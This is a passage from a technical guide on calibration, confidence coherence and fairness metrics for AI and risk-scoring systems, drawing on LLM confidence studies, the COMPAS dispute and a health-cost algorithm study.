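Suppose the invoice assistant reports 70% confidence in all its advice. It is right 90% of the time about regular suppliers and 50% of the time about new ones, and each type accounts for half of the invoices. Overall accuracy is 70%, so ECE is zero, but the confidence is 20 points too low for every regular supplier and 20 points too high for every new one. If new suppliers' share of invoices grows to 80%, overall accuracy falls to $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 58\%$, even though accuracy on each type is unchanged. The same cancellation can hide calibration errors for groups of people, a problem that fairness measures address.

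Calibration therefore describes a system and a population together. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, show how much the population can matter. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, to give its confidence along with its answers to four sets of factual questions:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 |
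| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 |

The model's confidence fell far less than its accuracy as the questions got harder. A supplier who quoted the TriviaQA figure would be truthful, but the figure would be nearly useless to a customer whose questions resembled those in SimpleQA.

A change in the data over time affects calibration in the same way as moving to another question set. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the classic result from Ovadia and colleagues (2019) that calibration gets worse when the data shift, even where accuracy partly holds up. That work predates today's language models, but the arithmetic behind it still applies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast classifiers, gives an example in which a change in the base rate lowers accuracy only modestly but raises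 expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.01 to 0.15.

If only the base rate has changed (label shift), a formula can correct the probabilities. With an old base rate $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$,

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

A sepsis score calibrated on wards where 3.3% of patients have sepsis understates the risk in an intensive care ward where 20% do. The odds of sepsis for a given set of readings are about 7.3 times higher there, so a patient with a score of 10% has about a 45% chance of having sepsis. This calculation assumes that the two groups of patients differ only in how common sepsis is. If they differ in other ways, the hospital needs outcome data from the intensive care ward.

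### Getting a confidence from a language model

The triage score is already a number, but a language model writes prose, so the operator has to choose how to get a confidence from it. There are three common ways:

- *Stated confidence*: ask the model for a probability along with its answer.
- *Token probability*: combine the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, usually as a geometric mean so that long answers are not penalised. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give $(0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5)^{1/3} = 0.71$. Another version asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as a share of the combined probability of "True" and "False".
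- *Agreement*: ask the same question many times and take the share of answers that have the same meaning.

None of these is automatically the probability that an answer is correct. A token probability also reflects wording, since a model may split probability across several ways of phrasing the same fact. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, so a model that makes the same mistake in all 16 samples scores 100%.

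In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared the methods on 1,500 hard factual questions, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and 16 answers per question. They also tested whether the confidence values obeyed the rules of probability. Their calibration measure, RMSCE, squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in ECE.

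| Source of confidence | RMSCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Agreement was much better on both measures, but it requires 16 times as many answers, and a typical error of 25 points is still too large to read the figure as a probability. The main comparison also covers only one model and one type of question.

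A wider comparison favoured a different method, scoring the hedging words in a model's answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers subjects from physics to law. A second model scored words such as "probably" and "might", and these scores generally worked better than stated numbers or token probabilities. The comparison left out agreement because of the computation it requires. Some of the method's apparent success came from small models that didn't follow the instructions. The second model often rated their malformed answers as uncertain, and many of those answers were also wrong.

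Tao and colleagues found that confidence was less reliable on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions, and that good calibration did not guarantee higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. A model's accuracy was also a poor indicator of its calibration. GPT-4.1 was among the more accurate models but was poorly calibrated, while a large Qwen3 model was less accurate but better calibrated.

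Details of how confidence is measured can decide which method looks best. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five small open models on four question sets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it when they computed its token probability. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

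The average ECE of token probabilities was almost the same in both cases (0.309 and 0.308) because probabilities that had been too low became too high. Their AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, above the 0.702 for stated confidence. The method with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, so a claim that token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence means little without the exact prompt.

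For commercial models, stated confidence is often the only confidence measure that is easy to obtain, since many providers do not return token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unanswerable by anyone who had not been at a particular place. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

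The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, although the researchers treat it as a measure of calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored $0.827 \times 0.173 = 0.143$. Its actual confidence improved on that by 0.04. A human volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105, whereas a constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The two Brier scores are nearly identical, but the volunteer's confidence was far more informative about which answers were right. This comparison uses only one person, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it does not establish how people compare with models in general.

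Studies disagree about whether the training that turns a raw model into an assistant damages calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites findings from 2023 that this training can make token probabilities less well calibrated. Tao and colleagues found the opposite in the Qwen3 family, where the trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC on all their measures. Matta and colleagues compared two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 questions per task. Further training on human preferences slightly improved the calibration of agreement, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance. An operator can't infer a new model's calibration from how its developer trained it.

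### Correcting confidence with local data

An operator who knows the outcomes of enough past cases can correct a system's probabilities without changing the model. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every probability by a constant $T$, which is unrelated to the temperature that controls randomness in a model's answers. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The operator chooses the $T$ that gives the best log score on those past cases.

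*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It pools neighbouring cases, as Dimitriadis and colleagues' diagram does, and replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its group. For one of the Niamey rain forecasts, it changed every value from 17% to 38% into 12.5%, and every value from 40% to 81% into 48.1%.

The outcomes should come from the place where people will use the system, and the operator should hold some of them back for testing. Testing needs separate cases because isotonic regression always matches the observed frequencies in the cases used to fit it, so its calibration error there is zero. Rare conditions again require a lot of data. The roughly 33 cases of sepsis in 1,000 hospital stays can show whether the score is much too high overall but are too few to check each part of its range.

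Recalibration can't add discrimination. Temperature scaling keeps every case in the same order, and isotonic regression changes that order only by giving some cases the same score. Recalibration can therefore turn System C into System B, but System A will still give every case the same number. This limit matters in practice for small language models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If a model states the same number each time, recalibration can only replace it with the model's average accuracy on those answers.

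A single correction applied to every score can't separate groups that share a score. If the invoice assistant states 70% for both regular and new suppliers, the operator can change this to 90% for regular suppliers and 50% for new ones only by fitting a separate correction for each type, which requires enough checked invoices from both.

A correction can also stop working when the inputs change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling for satellite-image models on clear images, then tested the models on images obscured by cloud. For one model under heavy cloud, ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. To explain why corrections transfer poorly in language models, Xi and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, rescaling the confidence would not fix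 the underlying problem.

Some calibration methods work better than others on data they weren't fitted to. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted an agreement-based correction on one group of languages and tested it on others, where its calibration error was 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities. Xi and colleagues used a signal from the model's internal activations to retrain it to state better-calibrated confidence, which cut average ECE on unfamiliar question sets from 0.542 to 0.113. Retraining requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of a commercial API usually don't have.

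Even a change of settings can make a correction unreliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studied a related technique, which uses past cases to produce sets of answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. When the past cases came from the same compression and temperature settings as the live model, the sets on one benchmark contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, averaged over eight models. When they came from other settings of the same models, the figure fell to 63.9%. If the invoice assistant's provider switches to a compressed version of its model, the operator should stop relying on the old correction until staff have checked a new sample of advice.

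## Are a system's confidence statements consistent with one another?

An operator can check whether a system's confidence statements are consistent with one another without the known outcomes that a calibration check requires. Suppose the forecasting system gives a 70% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates by June and a 50% chance that it won't. The operator can see months before June that these conflict, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

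*Confidence coherence* has no settled definition. Matta and colleagues use "structural coherence" only for following the rules of probability and treat stability under rewording separately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also uses "coherence" to mean that a model gives similar confidence each time it reassesses the same answer. Here the term covers both following the rules of probability and stability under rewording. It does not depend on how smoothly a text reads, so a fluent briefing can be incoherent in this sense if it puts the chance of a rate cut at 70% on its first page and at 50% on its third.

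Researchers run three kinds of test:

- *Probability rules*: do the numbers for related claims fit together?
- *Rewording and repetition*: does the same question get the same number when someone rephrases or repeats it?
- *Action*: does the system do what its confidence implies, for example by *abstaining* (declining to answer, or passing the case to a person) when its confidence is low?

### The rules and the price of breaking them

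A system's confidence in answers that exclude one another must add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the answers cover every possibility. A claim can't be more probable than anything it entails. For example, a rate cut by June entails a cut by December, so the probability given for June can't be higher than the one for December. The probability that two claims are both true must follow the product rule, $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$.

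The classic reason for obeying these rules is a betting argument from the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926). In it, each probability is the price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. A forecaster who gives 0.7 to a cut and 0.5 to no cut will pay 1.20 for both tickets. Exactly one pays out, so the forecaster loses 0.20 whatever the bank does. If the prices had added up to 0.80, the forecaster would have lost 0.20 by selling both tickets.

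Breaking the entailment rule also guarantees a loss. A forecaster who gives 40% for a cut by June and 35% for a cut by December buys the June ticket for 0.40 and sells the December ticket for 0.35. The forecaster loses 0.05 at the start and cannot recover it, because whenever the June ticket pays, the forecaster must also pay out on the December one.

When a system's confidence statements are inconsistent, a decision can depend on how someone phrased the question. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes this problem, which operators are more likely to face than a bettor who exploits the inconsistency. Suppose staff pay an invoice when it is at least 60% likely to be genuine. If an assistant gives 0.7 to "this invoice is genuine" and 0.5 to "this invoice is not genuine", staff would pay under the first wording but refuse under the second, which implies only a 50% chance that the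 invoice is genuine.

Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate. Lowering both rate-cut forecasts by 0.1 makes them 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If the bank cuts, the two squared errors total 0.32 instead of 0.34, and if it doesn't, 0.72 instead of 0.74. The coherent pair has the better Brier score either way. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that extends this result to other proper scoring rules.

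### Passing a test by always being certain

The calibration results from Matta and colleagues belong to a set of seven measurements, the *C1 metrics*, which they presented in a workshop paper in July 2026:

| Property | Requirement | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Confidence in the different answers to a question adds up to 1 | SimpleQA |
| Conjunction consistency | Confidence in a two-step question follows the product rule | MuSiQue |
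| Entailment monotonicity | Confidence is no lower on a logically easier question | MuSiQue |
| Prompt invariance | Rewording the question leaves confidence unchanged | ParaRel |
| Generation invariance | Rewording the answer leaves confidence unchanged | SimpleQA |
| Calibration | Confidence matches the share of correct answers | SimpleQA |
| Discrimination | Correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones | SimpleQA |

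SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and ParaRel contains facts worded in several ways. MuSiQue's questions take two steps to answer, as in "Where was the director of this film born?" The easier version of that question includes the director's name.

The main model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, nearly always stated a confidence close to 100%. Such a *saturated* measure can pass several tests trivially. If every confidence is 1, the product rule holds because 1 = 1 × 1, an easier question never gets a lower number, and rewording a question doesn't change its number. Stated confidence missed the product rule by only 0.060 on average. Matta and colleagues also attribute the low violation rate on the entailment test, 4.9%, to saturation.

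The problem appeared in the test of normalisation, which checks whether the model's stated confidences in its different answers to a question add up to 1. The model often gave several different answers over its 16 attempts at a question and was almost certain of each. Its confidences missed a total of 1 by 5.055 on average, so they added up to about 6.

Agreement among the 16 answers also passes the normalisation test trivially, because shares always add up to 1. But it can fail the other tests because it varies widely between questions. It missed the product rule by 0.257 on average, and on 31.0% of the MuSiQue questions it was lower for the easier version.

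### What the 31% figure means

Reading that figure as a rate of contradictory beliefs requires assuming, as Matta and colleagues state, that the frequency with which a model gives an answer equals its degree of belief in it. This is doubtful, because the frequency depends on the temperature, and a degree of belief shouldn't change with a setting that the operator controls. For example, a model that chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 gives the first answer $0.6^2/(0.6^2 + 0.4^2) = 69\%$ of the time at 0.5, the setting in these experiments, and always gives it at zero. Matta and colleagues reply that a violation makes the number unusable as a probability whether the fault lies in the beliefs or in the measurement.

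Chance can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose a model's top answer has a 70% chance of coming up on each version of a question, which breaks no rule. With 16 answers to each version, the easier one would still get the lower figure about 42% of the time.

Some drops in confidence may also be rational. For example, a model might assign 95% probability to Anna being the director and 100% to Anna having been born in France, so its confidence in "France" is at least 95%. The easier version states that the director was Berta, whose birthplace the model has little information about, and its confidence falls to 40%. The test counts this as a violation, although the drop comes from correcting a mistaken first step.

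The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model's beliefs conflict. Results for five other models ranged from 14% to 40%, but their standard errors imply that each is based on only about 14 to 40 questions. The safer conclusion is that operators should check agreement figures before using them in a calculation that requires probabilities.

### Rewording the question

When Matta and colleagues reworded a ParaRel question, agreement changed by 0.163 on average. Part of this change is due to chance. Even if the top answer has a 70% chance of coming up under both wordings, agreement will differ by about 0.13 on average between two sets of 16 answers.

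The paper is inconsistent about how model size affects sensitivity to rewording. One passage describes smaller models as more sensitive, while the discussion describes sensitivity as increasing with size in the Llama family. The results for individual Llama models support the discussion. The average spread rises from 0.252 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.280, 0.498 and 0.625 in the 3-, 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. In the two Gemma models, it falls from 0.677 in the smaller to 0.541 in the larger, so size is not a reliable guide to sensitivity. Asking the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason step by step cut its average product-rule error from 0.244 to 0.144 but barely changed its sensitivity to rewording.

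Li and colleagues measured the noise directly in two models: Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of their 160 items had three labels, exactly one of which applied. For every label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not. This gave 480 pairs of answers, and the two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1.

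| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| "Yes" to both or "no" to both | 32 pairs | 200 pairs | 57 pairs |

Jev's answers varied slightly when the researchers repeated a question, but that variation alone would produce an average distance of only about 0.013 in a coherent system, so most of the 0.064 is real inconsistency. The Qwen model's sums were too low by one method and too high by the other, so its incoherence depends partly on how the operator obtains the number. The comparison covers only one language model, with its reasoning mode off, and Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 passed this kind of test almost perfectly.

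The test also revealed a bias in Jev without needing an answer key. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so the three probabilities should add up to 1 and so average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, and they added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Dividing them by their total makes them add up to 1, but didn't bring them closer to the probabilities Jev gave when the same labels were options in one multiple-choice question. The average difference was 0.091 before rescaling and 0.096 after. Li and colleagues therefore advise against mixing probabilities from different question forms in one decision rule.

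Training on outcomes can improve coherence as a side effect. Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. When the model reassessed the same answer several times, its confidence usually varied little. Its confidence in competing answers added up to nearly 1 on the kind of question used in training. On unfamiliar question sets, the total exceeded 1, but by less than for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

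### Does the system act on its confidence?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing. With confidence $c$, answering has an expected value of $c - \lambda(1 - c)$, so it pays to answer only when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The required confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

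Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them answer or abstain. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. A consistent model would answer only when its stated confidence was high enough to justify the risk. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, the models' choices fit this rule between 12% and 62% of the time. GPT-5-mini's choices fit it only 26% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 67% when it needed 91% to justify answering. Explicitly instructing the models to use their stated confidence made almost no difference.

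An operator can apply the rule in code outside the model. This raised GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. Abstaining from every question would have scored zero, so the model still lost points with the rule applied perfectly, because its confidence was too high. A model can also pass this test trivially by always stating 99% confidence and always answering, which follows the rule for every penalty up to 99.

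*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a closer link between confidence and action. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a later step whether to give a user the answer or "I don't know". In four models run without a reasoning mode, confidence ratings in words predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap of this kind.

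These results are compatible. Kumaran tested whether models keep the answers in which they state more confidence, while Wang and colleagues tested whether the cutoff moves when the penalty for mistakes rises. A model can rank its answers by confidence and still use a cutoff that is far too low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates one such cutoff. With no instruction about when to abstain, Gemma 27B was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 38.6%. By the formula above, that cutoff suits a penalty of about 0.63, meaning a mistake loses less than a correct answer gains, which few companies would want for their invoice assistant.

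### Coherent and wrong

Coherence tests are attractive mainly because they need no ground truth. They can also be very cheap. Li and colleagues paid under eight US cents for all 3,360 of their calls to Jev.

A failed test also sets a minimum for the total error. If the true chance of a rate cut is $p$, forecasts of 0.7 for a cut and 0.5 for no cut are wrong by $|0.7 - p|$ and $|0.5 - (1 - p)|$. These errors add up to at least 0.2 for every value of $p$, but the test can't show which forecast is further off.

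A system can pass consistency tests and still make inaccurate forecasts. Forecasts of 0.9 for a cut and 0.1 for no cut add up to 1, but if the true chance of a cut is 10%, each is wrong by 80 percentage points. Li and colleagues note that a system could pass all their tests by giving 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation, which would be useless to anyone trying to choose between the labels. Only data can show whether more coherent systems also tend to make better forecasts.

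A system's confidence in a statement can also be stable given its other beliefs and still be wrong. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied 12 open-weight models in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. For each statement a model accepted, they assumed each of the other statements it did not reject, one at a time, and counted how often the accepted statement kept enough support. They estimated support from the models' internal activations, so this is not a behavioural metric. At most 0.21% of the pairs they checked were exactly coherent, but the median correction needed to make a pair coherent was small, at 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the subject.

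Dies and colleagues then challenged the models' answers in conversation. Among statements with similar initial support, support for the less stable ones shifted more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11. They don't recommend maximising stability, because a false belief that survives all counterevidence would also score high.

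## Which fairness measure fits which decision?

A system can work well on average but badly for some of the people it affects. For example, the invoice assistant's 70% confidence matched its overall accuracy but was 20 points too high for every new supplier. To find such differences, an operator computes the same metric for each group and compares the results. Choosing the metric is harder, because a system that treats two groups equally by one measure often treats them unequally by another.

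### Five ways to compare groups

Each common measure corresponds to a different question that an affected person might ask. In the table, the system flags a person when their score reaches the threshold, and "the condition" is what the system predicts.

| Measure | What must be the same in each group | The affected person's question |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of people flagged | Does the system flag people like me as often as others? |
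| Equal false-negative rates | Share of people with the condition whom the system misses | If I have the condition, how likely is the system to miss me? |
| Equal false-positive rates | Share of people without the condition whom the system flags | If I don't have it, how likely is a false alarm? |
| Equal predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the condition (PPV) | If the system flags me, how likely is it to be right? |
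| Calibration within groups | How often the condition occurs at each score | Does a score of 30% mean 30% for people like me? |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is one minus sensitivity, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is one minus specificity. Researchers often call equal selection rates *statistical parity* and equal predictive value *predictive parity*. A system with equal FNRs meets *equal opportunity*, and one that also has equal FPRs meets *equalised odds*.

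The last two measures in the table sound alike, but a score can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a hospital flags every patient whose predicted risk is at least 25%, and the flagged patients all score 30% in one group and 60% in the other. If the scores are calibrated, 30% of the flags are correct in the first group and 60% in the second.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links three of these measures to the base rate. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. The system correctly flags $Np(1 - \text{FNR})$ of them. For each correct alert there are $(1 - \text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones, and the false alerts fall on the $N(1 - p)$ people without the condition. Dividing the number of false alerts by the number of those people gives

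$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 3,000 people, both with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| People with the condition | 600 | 1,200 |
| True positives | 420 | 840 |
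| False positives | 280 | 560 |
| People without the condition | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| False-positive rate | 11.7% | 31.1% |

Group B has twice as many true positives, so at the same PPV it also has twice as many false positives, spread over fewer healthy people. As a result, a healthy person in group B is 2.7 times as likely to get a false alarm. This happens even if the score never uses group membership. The gap disappears only at a PPV of 100%, where nobody gets a false alarm.

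Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores before anyone applies a threshold to them. They required calibration within groups and two kinds of balance: people with the condition should have the same average score in each group, and so should people without it.

Call these two averages $x$ and $y$. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

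$$p = px + (1-p)y, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x).$$

With base rates of 20% and 40%, $y$ would have to equal both $0.25(1-x)$ and $0.67(1-x)$. Both can be true only if prediction is perfect, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, either its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

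When base rates are equal, the three conditions can all hold, but they don't have to. Suppose the triage score gives half the patients in one group 10% and the other half 50%. It gives everyone in a second group 30%, perhaps because the hospital has little information about their medical history. Both groups have a base rate of 30%, and the score is calibrated in each. If the hospital flags scores of 40% or more, it misses 17% of the cases in the first group and all of them in the second.

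### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests, and counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. The selection and arrest rates below come from its published counts.

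| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the labels had similar predictive value in both groups. Other critics of the investigation pointed out that the scores were calibrated.

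The two sides were comparing different rows of the same table. Because the base rates differed and the PPVs were similar, the error rates had to differ somewhat, but the equation doesn't determine by how much. If white defendants had kept their PPV of 59% and had the same FNR as Black defendants (28%), their FPR would have been about 32% instead of 23%, and the FPR gap would have been 13 points instead of 21.

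*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the two-year dataset had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the finding that started the dispute still holds.

### Deciding which difference to accept

If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the operator has to let at least one measure differ between groups. In the worked example, if the operator matches group B's FPR to group A's 11.7% and keeps the PPV at 60% in both groups, the system flags only 315 of the 1,200 people in group B who have the condition, and the group's FNR rises from 30% to 74%. If the operator equalises both error rates instead, the PPV becomes 80% in group B and stays at 60% in group A.

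Chouldechova prefers the second option in at least some cases. In the COMPAS data, matching the FPRs at equal PPV would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, while allowing a small difference in PPV made a wide range of error rates possible. An operator can do this by setting a different threshold for each group. The objection is that two people with the same calibrated score, and so the same risk, could then get different decisions because of their group.

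Which difference is easiest to accept depends on how a flag affects the person flagged. A patient with sepsis who gets no alert may die, while a false alert leads to an extra examination for a healthy patient. Equal false negative rates are therefore the natural first choice for emergencies. The 2025 review *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* reports that clinical studies most often use this measure, alone or with equal specificity. It describes choosing a metric as a policy decision because the trade-offs in critical care differ from those in screening.

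Overall accuracy can be higher for the group whose cases a model misses more often. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models that predict complications after surgery at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In the first test of the model for unplanned readmission, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, but sensitivity was 13.8 points lower. Women had a lower readmission rate, and at a shared threshold the model gave them fewer false alarms but missed a larger share of their readmissions.

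In the COMPAS data, white defendants had a lower base rate, fewer false alarms and more misses than Black defendants. This favoured white defendants because a flag could mean detention. The same pattern would disadvantage a group of patients if a flag brought extra care, so an operator can't tell from the error rates alone which group a system favours.

When a flag leads to something costly for the person, such as detention, an invasive test or a frozen payment, people who did nothing to warrant it have the strongest complaint, and equal FPRs address it. Chouldechova shows that if a flag raises a penalty from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$, the average difference in penalty between two groups of people who don't reoffend is

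$$(t_{\max} - t_{\min})(\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_2).$$

If each COMPAS flag had added ten days in jail, Black defendants who were not rearrested would have spent about two more days there on average than white defendants who were not rearrested.

Northpointe's case for positive predictive value (PPV) starts from the position of a judge, who sees the label but not the future and needs to know how much risk the label indicates. If the same label meant a 40% risk for one group and a 70% risk for another, a judge would be wrong to treat it the same way for both. PPV is also the better measure when the burden falls mainly on the organisation, because it gives the share of interventions that went to people who needed them. But a score can produce equally reliable labels for both groups and still flag innocent people in one group far more often, so equal PPV doesn't resolve the defendant's complaint.

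When places are limited, as in a care programme that takes the patients with the highest scores, a given score should stand for the same level of need in every group, as calibration within groups requires. Some people prefer equal selection rates. Chouldechova considers those well suited to jobs and university admissions, where the law may require similar proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. In allocating care by medical need, if one group is sicker, selecting the same proportion of each group leaves out sicker patients in favour of healthier ones.

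Whichever measure the operator picks, it should report each group's rate as well as the difference between them. A hospital could equalise its false negative rates by missing more cases in the group it had served better, and the difference alone would not show that nobody had benefited.

### When the recorded outcome is the problem

All five measures except equal selection rates compare the system with recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a system can pass and still be unfair.

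The best-documented example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. It did not use race as an input.

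The score was close to calibrated for cost in both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the score was badly miscalibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately had to understate Black patients' need.

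Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used health records from the year the score was meant to predict, which no hospital would have in advance, so the results of retraining are a better guide to what is practical. When the researchers trained new models, the top group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black if it predicted active chronic conditions. But the second group accounted for a smaller share of all costs, 12.1% instead of 16.5%.

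Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. But blood pressure, blood sugar and several other test results supported the same finding.

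The COMPAS figures have a similar weakness because they record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and three quarters in the other, the recorded base rates are 20% and 30%. That difference seems to make equal error rates impossible, but it comes entirely from policing.

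A similar problem arises in triage when doctors test one group for sepsis less often. Some of that group's cases never reach the records, and if the system raised no alert for those patients, the hospital counts that as correct. The recorded FNR can therefore be lowest for the group that gets the worst care. Recomputing the metric won't reveal this, so the hospital has to test patients from each group at random, or compare recorded diagnoses with an outcome that depends less on who gets care, such as death.

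### How small groups limit the evidence

A measured gap may be due to chance. If two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ relevant cases and an error rate near $r$, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

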